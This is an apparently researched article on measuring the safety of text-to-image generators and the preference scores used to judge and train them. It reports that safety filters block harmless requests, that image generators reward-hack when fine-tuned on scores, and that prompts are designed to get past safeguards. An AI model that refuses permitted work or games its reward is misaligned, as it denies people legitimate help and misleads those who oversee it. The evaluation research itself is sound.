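GPT-4o also had the advantage of being instructed to check for violence, sexual content, self-harm and other harms. The preference models cannot take such instructions, so they received only the caption and the image.

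### When the instruction asks for harm

When a prompt asks for something harmful, the image that follows it more closely is usually less safe. A score that rewards faithfulness then favors the unsafe image, even if it doesn't reward harm itself.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people's choices depend on an image's appeal plus 1.5 times the share of the prompt it satisfies. Two equally appealing images show a fight, but only one includes blood and a knife. If the prompt asks for the blood and the knife, the violent image might satisfy all of it and the milder one 60%. The violent image then leads by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 65% of people choose it. If the prompt asks for a friendly sparring match, the milder image might satisfy all of it and the violent one 60%, so about 65% choose the milder image.

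A score that predicts these votes perfectly would get every pair of the first kind wrong and every pair of the second kind right. Its safety accuracy would be 18% in a test where 82% of the pairs are of the first kind, and 82% if the proportions were reversed, even though the same score is used in both tests and does not account for harm in either.

The instructions in MJ-Bench therefore matter a great deal. For nudity, the captions appear to have described the explicit image. The paper's examples of original captions mention nude people, and for a subset called "evasive", the researchers had a language model write captions in indirect, artistic language to steer the scorer toward the unsafe image. For toxicity, MJ-Bench does not specify whether the scorer saw the original prompt or the cleaned one, but the results in the breakdown suggest the cleaned one. The last column gives the accuracy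 on distorted images, from the image-quality part.

| Scorer | Toxicity | Evident nudity | Subtle nudity | Evasive captions | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 94.4% | 20.8% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 19.3% |
| Aesthetic Score | 57.3% | 14.6% | 14.2% | 55.2% | 52.1% |
| PickScore | 86.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 48.2% | 79.3% |
| HPSv2.1 | 87.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 30.8% | 51.7% |
| ImageReward | 95.5% | 31.1% | 27.4% | 10.2% | 33.3% |

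These figures do not add up to the overall ones, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted ties here, so only the large differences are worth interpreting. The largest is between toxicity and nudity. CLIPScore picked the safe image in 94% of toxicity pairs and in a small minority of nudity pairs. That is what one would expect of a text-matching score if the toxicity instruction described the safe image and the nudity caption described the unsafe one. (BLIP, another text-matching network, scored 4.5% on toxicity, but it also did far worse than the others on alignment, so its scores may contain an error.)

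The preference models' high toxicity scores are therefore not evidence that they detect harm, and their low nudity scores are not good evidence that they favor nudity.

But the captions can't fully explain these results. The Aesthetic Score doesn't use the caption, yet it rated the covered image higher in only about 14% of the evident and subtle pairs. PickScore and HPSv2.1 also did much worse than CLIPScore on these pairs.

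The inpainting is a likely cause, since a preference model could reasonably give an image a lower score for a badly painted shirt. A good scorer should mark down the inpainted image in the image-quality part, where it is the distorted one, but prefer it in the nudity pairs, where it is the safe one. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the Aesthetic Score were the best of the five scorers at spotting distorted images, and they also chose the covered image least often in the evident and subtle pairs. However, five scorers are too few to prove the connection, and the researchers used different inpainting models for the two parts.

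PickScore did far better on the evasive subset than on the other nudity pairs, although the evasive captions were supposed to make the task harder. The Aesthetic Score also improved, so the images must have differed. Comparing the subsets therefore doesn't isolate the effect of evasive wording.

The conflict between faithfulness and safety also appears in comparisons of whole generators. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had a language model rewrite news captions as harmful prompts, then gave these prompts to five open image generators with external safety filters turned off. On prompts for gore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the highest average ImageReward score (0.93) and the highest share of images that people judged violent (98%). Su and colleagues, whose work makes generators follow prompts better, acknowledge that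 this could help people make non-consensual imagery. It could also defeat safety measures that depend on generators being imprecise.

A high score for a gory picture is arguably correct if the prompt asked for gore. A horror film's art department, for example, would want such a picture to score highly. But if the score is correct in such cases, it cannot also be evidence that the picture is fit to show to the public.

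### Training generators on the judges' choices

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a generator is trained on the judges' choices. Each of six judges picked the better image in 4,200 training pairs for alignment and 1,200 for safety, and the team then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to favor the chosen images. Three of the researchers rated the results on 100 prompts for each topic. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better.

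| Source of feedback | Alignment | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4V | 2.68 | 1.94 |
| InternVL | 3.05 | 2.35 |

HPSv2.1's feedback produced the best average rank on alignment and the worst on safety. The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain. On safety, HPSv2.1 was only 0.04 behind the open model InternVL. When all the generators started from the same random noise, InternVL came last on safety and HPSv2.1 came third on alignment. Still, HPSv2.1 was consistently near the top on alignment and near the bottom on safety, while Gemini Ultra did well on both.

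The vision-language judges again had instructions to look for unsafe content, and HPSv2.1 did not. One of the sample prompts asks for a naked woman admiring the scenery. The generator trained on GPT-4o's choices gave her clothes, which made the image safer but less faithful, while the one trained on HPSv2.1's choices produced an image that the researchers censored in the paper. Some of HPSv2.1's poor safety rank comes from prompts like this, where doing what the user asked produces an unsafe image.

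### Why rating harmlessness did not make ImageReward a safety score

ImageReward had the lowest safety accuracy of the three preference models, even though its annotators considered harmlessness. Xu and colleagues trained it only on the final rankings, so a judgment that an image was violent affected the model only if it changed the ranking.

Few pairs can have contained one image that was more harmful than the other, since most prompts in an ordinary collection are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of every 100 pairs did, and that annotators always ranked the safer image higher. A score that didn't measure harm would get about one of those two pairs right by chance, so learning to detect harm perfectly would raise its accuracy by only one percentage point. Because annotators often disagreed, a gain that small would be hard to notice during training.

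Even so, ImageReward may have learned something about sexual content. It rated the covered image higher in 31% of the evident nudity pairs, more than any other score in the table. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found a similar difference between scores. For all five generators, the average ImageReward was lower on sexual prompts than on the original news captions, while the average HPSv2.1 was higher. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ImageReward fell from 0.65 to 0.40, and HPSv2.1, multiplied by 100, rose from 26.28 to 28.07.

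ImageReward may lower scores for sexual images to some extent. Its scores dropped least for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the two generators that produced sexual content least often. The drop could also mean that the generators were bad at drawing what the sexual prompts described, since people found sexual content in only 48% of those images. But if that were the main cause, these two generators should have had some of the largest drops. With only five generators, this is only weak evidence.

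It shows no such tendency with violence. Every generator's average ImageReward and HPSv2.1 scores were higher on the gore prompts than on the news captions, although people found violent content in 89% of the images from the gore prompts. This doesn't prove that the scores reward blood, because the two sets of prompts differ in many ways and scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. But a developer would get no warning of the violence from the average score.

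PickScore's training data may also matter. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that these data include a notable number of sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts, while the makers of HPSv2 cleaned theirs. The paper warns that training a generator on PickScore may make its images more sexual even when the prompt isn't. That is plausible, but the unsuitable prompts cannot be the main reason for the nudity results, since HPSv2.1 did just as badly as PickScore on those pairs.

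### Newer scores and judges

There seems to be no published test of HPSv3 on pairs of safe and unsafe images. Ma and colleagues tested how well it predicts votes and used it to rank 11 generators on 132,000 images, but they did not use safety labels for either. Its other results suggest that its scores might respond differently to different harms. It tends to score pleasant pictures higher even when the prompt asks for anger or ugliness, so it could well favor the milder image in a violent pair. That would look like sensitivity to harm but would reflect a preference for pleasant images, which would not protect against an attractive image that is sexually explicit.

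No published work appears to have tested current vision-language judges on such pairs either. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark with six parts instead of four, again concludes that vision-language models give more accurate feedback on safety than smaller scoring models do. The best judge on average in that version was still GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models probably recognize unsafe content at least as well, but an evaluator can't assume that they tie less often.

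A scorer can learn to tell safe images from unsafe ones if it is trained on safety labels. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small vision-language models on images marked safe or unsafe. On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, the models reached 92.1% and 93.6% with ties excluded, and 55.2% and 59.2% with ties counted as errors, far above PickScore's 37.2%. The models score safety separately from alignment and image quality.

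In the same paper, LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, scored 90.9% without ties but 5.6% with them, because it gave the two images different labels in only about 6% of the pairs. In another test, it classified 84.5% of single images correctly. A classifier gives both images the same label if its policy allows both or forbids both, and a covered-up version of an explicit image may still break a strict policy. A low score with ties can therefore mean that the classifier's threshold for unsafe images differs from that of the people who made the pairs.

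### Making better pairs

MJ-Bench's main weakness is that it used one instruction per image pair, so harm and faithfulness varied together. An evaluator can separate the two effects by scoring the same two images under three instructions. Suppose both images show a street protest, and one includes a badly injured man.

| Instruction | A score that only follows the prompt favors | A score that only avoids harm favors |
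|---|---|---|
| A street protest with a badly injured man | the unsafe image | the safe image |
| A peaceful street protest | the safe image | the safe image |
| A street protest | neither | the safe image |

The third instruction is the most informative because both images satisfy it. If the safe image scores higher under that instruction, the gap comes from the harm or from some other difference between the images. If the safe image also scores higher under the first instruction, the harm or other difference affects the score more than the missing part of the prompt does.

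The images need to match in quality to rule out other reasons for a difference in score. An evaluator who removes the injury with an inpainting model should also use that model to redraw a harmless area of the unsafe image, such as a patch of road, so that both images carry traces of editing. The Aesthetic Score provides a rough check. If it is much higher for one image, the two probably differ in looks as well as in safety.

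The pairs should cover each kind of harm in the content policy, and the report should give separate results for each. In MJ-Bench, nudity made up so much of the safety part that a single average hid the opposite result for toxicity. The results should include the shares of pairs in which the safe image won, the unsafe image won, and the two tied. Vision-language judges may also refuse to assess some images. The report should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show that the judge can tell the safe and unsafe images apart.

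## Measure safety on its own

Image pairs like those in MJ-Bench test whether a preference score detects harm. To measure how often a generator makes unsafe images, an evaluator has to give it a stated set of prompts, check each image against a written policy and report the unsafe rate, without using a preference score.

HEIM (Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models), a 2023 benchmark, made such counts part of general evaluation. It graded image models separately on 12 aspects, including prompt match, aesthetics, bias and toxicity, so a model that made beautiful images could still score poorly on toxicity. Its safety tests were narrow by later standards. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, point out that HEIM took its toxicity prompts from I2P, an older set meant to draw out inappropriate images, and did not divide toxicity into finer categories or cover privacy.

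### From a policy to an unsafe rate

1. Write the content policy. Define each category and give examples just inside and just outside the limit. Otherwise annotators have to decide for themselves whether a picture of surgery counts as gore.
2. Choose three kinds of prompts. Ordinary prompts are a random sample of what users type, and they show how often people will meet an unsafe image by accident. Harmful prompts ask for forbidden content. Borderline prompts are acceptable but resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a breastfeeding mother or a battlefield memorial.
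3. Generate the images with the same filters and prompt rewriting that users will have. Save every response, including error messages and replies in text.
4. Label the images. For T2ISafety, two people labeled each image independently, a third joined in when they disagreed, and the majority decided.
5. For each category and kind of prompt, report the number of requests, refusals, images and unsafe images.

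Suppose a service gets 500 borderline requests, refuses 60 and returns 440 images, of which 11 break the policy. The unsafe rate is 2.5% of images (11/440) or 2.2% of requests (11/500), and the refusal rate is 12% (60/500). A reader who has the four counts can work out all three rates.

### T2ISafety and its classifier

Li and colleagues divided T2ISafety's three domains into 12 tasks and 44 categories. Two of the domains are toxicity and privacy. Toxicity covers sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. They based these categories on regulations and on the terms of companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney. The test has 1,787 toxicity prompts and 646 privacy prompts, with about 300 per task except for identity documents, which have 50.

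The third domain, fairness, needs a different measure, because one picture of a man is not unfair but a thousand pictures of men may be. The team used 236 neutral prompts that describe "a person who is" or "has" something, then calculated

1 − H(P) / log n

where P is the distribution of the people shown over n groups and H is its entropy, which is highest when the groups are equally common. An even split scores 0, and a set with only one group scores 1. With two genders, a 75/25 split scores about 0.19. HunyuanDiT, the worst of the 12 main models on gender, scored 0.34, which corresponds to roughly 83% of one gender.

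To label images automatically, the researchers trained a vision-language model called ImageGuard on 68,000 images labeled by people. Its instructions define the categories, and it classifies each image as safe or as violating a particular category.

They compared ImageGuard's labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the classifier and people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If 80% of images are safe, a classifier that labels every image safe agrees with people 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0. On images from HunyuanDiT, which was not a source of training data, ImageGuard's kappa was 0.66 for toxicity and 0.61 for privacy. When CLIP was used as a safety classifier, its kappa was 0.17 for toxicity and 0.08 for privacy.

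CLIP is a weak baseline, and ImageGuard's accuracy varies a lot by task. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed images and false alarms, was 0.93 for sexual content and 0.47 for humiliation. On UnsafeBench, a dataset from another team, ImageGuard scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.56.

The table gives the unsafe rates of the 12 main models, converted from the safety rates in the paper's detailed breakdown. The first column of figures is the average over the six toxicity tasks.

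| Model | Toxicity average | Sexual | Violence | Disturbing | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 61% | 45% | 71% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41% | 72% | 45% | 54% | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 37% | 45% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| SDXL | 15% | 22% | 18% | 32% | 38% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 42% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 51% |
| SDXL-Lightning | 33% | 41% | 39% | 49% | 51% |
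| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 35% | 29% | 56% | 61% | 81% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 34% | 18% | 55% | 70% | 66% |
| Kandinsky 3 | 32% | 56% | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| Playground 2.5 | 30% | 17% | 54% | 61% | 54% |
| PixArt-α | 38% | 4% | 62% | 85% | 74% |
| HunyuanDiT | 39% | 12% | 58% | 72% | 59% |

SDXL had the lowest average by a wide margin, and newer models were not consistently safer than older ones. Small differences are not worth interpreting because most tasks have only about 300 prompts and ImageGuard also makes mistakes. The paper is also inconsistent. Its main table implies higher toxicity averages, such as 17% for SDXL and 50% for PixArt-α, and its text describes PixArt-α as prone to generating sexual content, although the breakdown gives it the lowest rate.

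### Prompt mix and small numbers

An overall unsafe rate depends on each category's share of the prompts. It is the sum of w × u over all categories, where w is a category's share and u is the unsafe rate within it.

The mix of sexual and violent prompts can change which model looks safer. With an even split, the table implies unsafe rates of 33% for PixArt-α and 53% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 10% sexual and 90% violent prompts, the rates are 56% and 47%, respectively.

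The share of harmful prompts affects the overall rate of flagged images even more. In *InGuard* (2026), a vision-language model labeled images from five recent open models. It flagged between 72% and 91% of images from prompts for gore, but only 0.4% to 3.2% of images from the other prompts. If 21% of prompts ask for gore, as in that test, a generator with rates of 90% and 2% has an overall rate of about 20%. If 1% do, which might be closer to ordinary use, its overall rate is under 3%.

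Rare failures need large samples. If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe image in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. A service with that rate would produce 10,000 unsafe images in every million, but about one in twenty tests of 300 images would find none. Since p is approximately 3/n, ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no failures.

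The calculation assumes independent trials, so 300 images from ten prompts are a much weaker test than 300 images from 300 prompts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives formulas for both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. If 100 prompts produce ten images each and 20 of the 1,000 images are unsafe, those 20 could come from as few as two prompts or as many as 20.

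Classifier errors also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images are unsafe, and a classifier finds eight of them but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It flags about 108 images, so the apparent unsafe rate is more than ten times the true rate. Human reviewers should therefore check the flagged images, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many unsafe images the classifier missed.

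### Refusals

A generator that refuses every request never makes an unsafe image, so refusals should be counted separately. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates system-level refusals, in which the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, in which the model replies with something like "I cannot generate this image." GPT-5 gave harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but mostly by refusing. The open models in that test never refused. Technical failures, such as timeouts, should also have their own count.

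Refusals can also distort other scores. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race. GPT Image 2's overall rate was 0.3%. Some of the refused prompts were neutral, such as one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. Nano Banana 2's average bias score therefore covers a different set of prompts from the other models' scores. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that every model answered and report the refusal rates alongside the scores.

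Protections against harmful requests can also block harmless ones. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested image editing and found that a Gemini system blocked 87.1% of edits with a harmful aim and 14.0% of harmless edits to safe images. A GPT system blocked 81.6% and 11.5%, respectively. Some of the safe images had themes close to a forbidden category, so the systems probably block a smaller share of everyday edits. The GPT system blocked only 22.4% of neutral edits to unsafe images, which suggests that it relied mainly on the wording of the request.

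### Current image models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports how the company's whole safety system handled prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table shows some results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release. The last column is calculated from the others and uses only the images a user would have seen.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe share of images shown |
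|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.4% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 4.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.2% |

Sexual content has one of the lowest unsafe rates per prompt. Per image shown, its rate is higher than that of wrongdoing, because the system blocked nearly everything else in the sexual content category. The card does not give the number of prompts in each category. The extremism percentages, including those for the previous version, are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If so, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.4% with zero failures observed.

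OpenAI found no statistically significant change from the previous version in the share of unsafe images shown. Automated tools produced the labels. The card has no figure for refusals of harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much ordinary use the blocking affects. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a newer release, Images 2.6.

A low rate on these categories is weak evidence about other harms. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests generators with requests for images that may not look shocking but are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as a forged record, a fake login page or a diagram that explains a dangerous procedure. Eleven current generators refused an average of 2.45% of the 669 requests. Nano Banana 2 refused 3.0%, compared with 21.2% of the stereotype prompts.

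Three vision-language judges rated the images from 1 to 5. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.4%, but its images had the highest average ratings for matching the prompt (4.64) and for fully realizing the intended harm (4.93). The judges' ratings closely matched human ratings on a sample of 300 images.

ImageGuard recognized 20.4% of the harmful images in this test. If it flagged nothing in 300 images of this kind, the true unsafe rate could still be almost 5%, compared with up to 1% if it caught every harmful image. GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy caught 62.6%. When Zhu's team had it check separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual support for that harm, it caught 90.8%. It flagged none of 200 harmless images of the same types, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

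### What safety training does to faithfulness

Developers can also train a generator to avoid unsafe images, and an evaluator should then check whether it still follows harmless prompts. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual checks, FID and CLIPScore, are too coarse to show this. They applied existing safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added TIFA, a measure based on questions about the details of each prompt, to the evaluation. "Attack success" is the average share of prompts, most of them written to get around safeguards, that produced nudity.

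| Method | Attack success | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| SaFeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 |
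| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 |

DES is the clearest case of the illusion. It nearly eliminated nudity, improved FID, and lowered CLIPScore by only one point, but it lowered TIFA by 4.7 points, and by 13 points on questions about food.

The case against CLIPScore is weaker than the title suggests. Apart from a tie between SLD and DES, CLIPScore ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA. Its score fell with the damage, but a one-point drop looks negligible on its scale. FID was more misleading because it improved for DES.

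Yousaf's team trace the loss to the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns prompts into vectors. They measure how widely the vectors spread around their average:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where B is the number of prompts, zᵢ is the vector for prompt i and z̄ is the average vector. With DES, S fell to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. When vectors move closer together, the generator has more trouble telling similar prompts apart. Adding a penalty for this contraction to DES raised TIFA to 74.5 while attack success stayed at 1.1%, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone. The team's full method, SAGE, also preserves which prompts are close to each other. It reached 75.4 on TIFA with an attack success of 1.2%, so strong protection against nudity need not cost much faithfulness.

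In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) report that safety training can increase faithfulness. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, using HPSv2's encoders to compare images with prompts. For an unsafe prompt, they shifted the prompt's vector toward a "safe" direction before the comparison, so the generator received a higher reward for depicting a safer version of the request. Inappropriate images on I2P fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and the GenEval score for faithfulness rose from 42.08% to 47.83%.

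Much of the rise in GenEval came from the training data, which included more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's. Training on only nudity prompts gave a score of 44.12%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Most of the larger gain came from prompts with two objects, while counting got slightly worse. The result is good evidence that safety training can avoid a large loss of faithfulness, but not that it improves faithfulness by itself. FID was misleading here too, worsening from 37.35 to 52.28 as GenEval improved.

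The abstract also combines results from two versions of the model. It reports 18.07% inappropriate images and a fall in nudity detections from 646 to 15. But the version with 18.07% inappropriate images had 31 detections, and the version with 15 detections had 33.43% inappropriate images.

### Disagreement over what is unsafe

Even a count of nudity depends on which body parts a policy forbids. Of the 31 detections in Kumar's study, 27 were feet, bellies or armpits, which few policies forbid. The count of breasts, genitals and buttocks alone fell from 304 to 4. In T2ISafety, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had an 81% unsafe rate for public figures, which would be quite different under the policy of a newspaper that allows political cartoons.

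In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that a single safety limit can't suit everyone. A medical teacher needs accurate anatomy that a general filter might block, while a parent may want a stricter filter. They propose fitting the limits to each user in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. The limits on illegal content, intellectual property and political content stay the same for all users.

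To train such a system, the researchers simulated 1,000 users with attributes such as age, gender, religion and health. GPT-4.1-mini inferred which categories of harmful content each user would ban. For a harmful prompt, training favors the safe image if the user bans the prompt's category and the harmful image if the user allows it. A small added network passes the user's profile to the generator.

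The argument for personalized safety limits is strongest for images that affect only the person who asked for them. Hateful or harassing images can hurt people who never chose the setting, so it is hard to justify leaving those two categories to the user. Inferring limits from a user's religion or health could also build stereotypes into the filters. Lei's team report high agreement (κ = 0.83) in a human check of the simulated preferences, but a preference that seems plausible for a described person may not be what a real person with that profile wants. Letting users set their own limits would avoid the need to infer them.

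An evaluator can handle much of this disagreement by having annotators record what each image shows, such as blood, nudity or a real person, as well as whether it breaks the policy. The evaluator can then use the same labels to calculate an unsafe rate under several policies. For example, a picture of surgery can count as unsafe for a children's app but acceptable for a medical school. Keeping every annotator's answer instead of just the majority answer also shows which categories people disagree about most.

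## Check what changes when a score is used for training or selection

The earlier tests score existing images. Developers also use preference scores to decide which images a generator makes or which ones people see. A score that passed those tests can do much worse when used this way, so an evaluator has to check the resulting images separately.

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection. The generator makes n images for a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change.

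A developer can also adjust the initial noise, the grid of random numbers that most image generators turn into a picture. In ReNO, which Mannering's team used on portraits, each step moves these numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues write one step as

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + η∇[K(εₜ) + λR(G(εₜ, p), p)]

where ε is the noise, G the generator, p the prompt and R the score. K is a term that restrains the changes to the noise, λ is the weight of the score, and η sets the size of the step.

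Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights. The generator makes several images for each training prompt, the preference model scores them, and training makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The new weights affect every later image, including those for prompts outside the training set.

### How selection finds a score's errors

Suppose 99 of every 100 images from a generator have quality spread evenly between 0 and 10, and their score equals their quality. The other image is glossy but omits half the prompt. Its quality is 2, and its score is 12. This score would rank about 98% of random pairs correctly, far more than any real preference score does.

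The table shows what happens when the score picks the best of n images.

| Images to choose from | Chance that a glossy image wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 15% | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| 64 | 47% | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| 256 | 92% | 11.8 | 2.6 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 images improves quality a great deal. Choosing from 64 or 256 raises the score further but lowers the quality, which is called over-optimization. This happens because a few glossy images get the highest scores despite their lower quality. They are too rare to affect the score's accuracy much, but a large enough batch will usually contain one, and it will be chosen.

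Some errors do less harm. If the score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, picking the highest-scoring of n outputs gives better quality as n grows. But on average only half of the selected output's lead in score comes from quality, and the rest is luck. Its score therefore exaggerates the improvement even when selection works.

Unlike selection, noise adjustment and fine-tuning can produce images that the generator would almost never have made by chance, and nobody will have tested the score on those images.

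*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) used several scores to select the best of 16, 64 and 256 images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The images selected using BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, got worse as the number of candidates grew. Selecting with ImageReward sometimes produced images in which the requested objects were only partly visible. The paper illustrates these problems with examples but doesn't count how often they occurred.

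Their remedy, TextNorm, compares the score for the real prompt with scores for similar but wrong prompts. For "two dogs", the wrong prompts might be "three dogs" and "two cats". The new score is

exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + Σ exp(rᵢ/τ))

where r₀ is the image's score for the real prompt, the rᵢ are its scores for the wrong ones, and τ controls how much the differences matter. With one wrong prompt, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that two prompts compete for one image. Good looks should matter less here, because they tend to raise the image's score for every prompt.

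People compared generators fine-tuned on TextNorm with others fine-tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. When the generators learned by imitating top-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as it lost, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly, its advantage on prompt match grew but image quality got worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned prompt match. The comparison used only 30 prompts, but it suggests that a score focused on faithfulness can also be optimized too strongly.

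### Training on preference scores alone

Ban and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, then tested it on 1,000 other prompts. Training on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered faithfulness, measured with their checklist, by about 14%. On FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by only 1.1%.

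The 33% change in preference score is hard to interpret because preference scores have no fixed zero. The checklist score does, so a 14% fall has a clear meaning: it would take a generator from meeting 70% of requirements to about 60%.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned generators on the 310 long prompts of Arena-T2I Hard. The table shows the share of requirements each version met, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

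| Trained on | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Four scores together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Training on a preference score evidently doesn't always reduce faithfulness. Training on PickScore alone raised it slightly on both generators, and training on HPSv3 raised it on FLUX.1-dev. These gains of two or three points could be due to chance, but they are not evidence of harm. The clearest loss came from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, which also lowered the share on DPG-Bench from 0.894 to 0.875.

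Images can also get worse while faithfulness stays the same. After training on ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images met about as many requirements as before. But when Gemini 3 Flash compared them with the original generator's images on both faithfulness and quality, it chose the trained generator's images only 32.8% of the time.

Combining ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward 2.0 (a score based on a vision-language model) didn't solve the problem. The resulting model won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Combining scores can cancel errors that differ between scores, but not a bias toward attractive images that they all share.

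Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar conflict when they trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small open generator, on HPSv2. The HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, but two measures of how well the pictures matched the prompt fell, including one based on an object detector. Training on the object detector instead produced simpler, less attractive pictures.

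However, training on HPSv2 raised the generator's rating for consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30 on another benchmark, WISE. Perhaps the original generator's images were so poor that better drawing made their contents easier to recognize. An evaluator who used only the detector would have reached the opposite conclusion about faithfulness from one who used only WISE.

Hong and colleagues also noticed structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets, with every reward they used. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with such faults and one without. HPSv2 scored the intact image higher in 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did so in about two thirds. Training on such a score penalizes these faults only weakly.

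Other signs are visible only across many images. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the score that guided training at first rose together with PickScore, which the researchers kept as an independent check, but PickScore later stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people nobody had asked for and drifting toward an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a style. A checklist based only on the prompt could miss both changes, so reviewers should also look through images for prompts that don't mention people or style.

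### Rewarding appeal and faithfulness together

When Ban's team trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and their checklist together, PickScore rose by 3.5% and faithfulness by 10.5%. Training on the checklist alone had raised faithfulness by only 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The 3.5% gain is larger than it looks. PickScores are typically around 21, so the gain is about 0.7 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that an image with that lead wins about 67% of votes.

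The usual training method, GRPO, compares 24 images for the same prompt. Each image gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A = (r − μ) / σ

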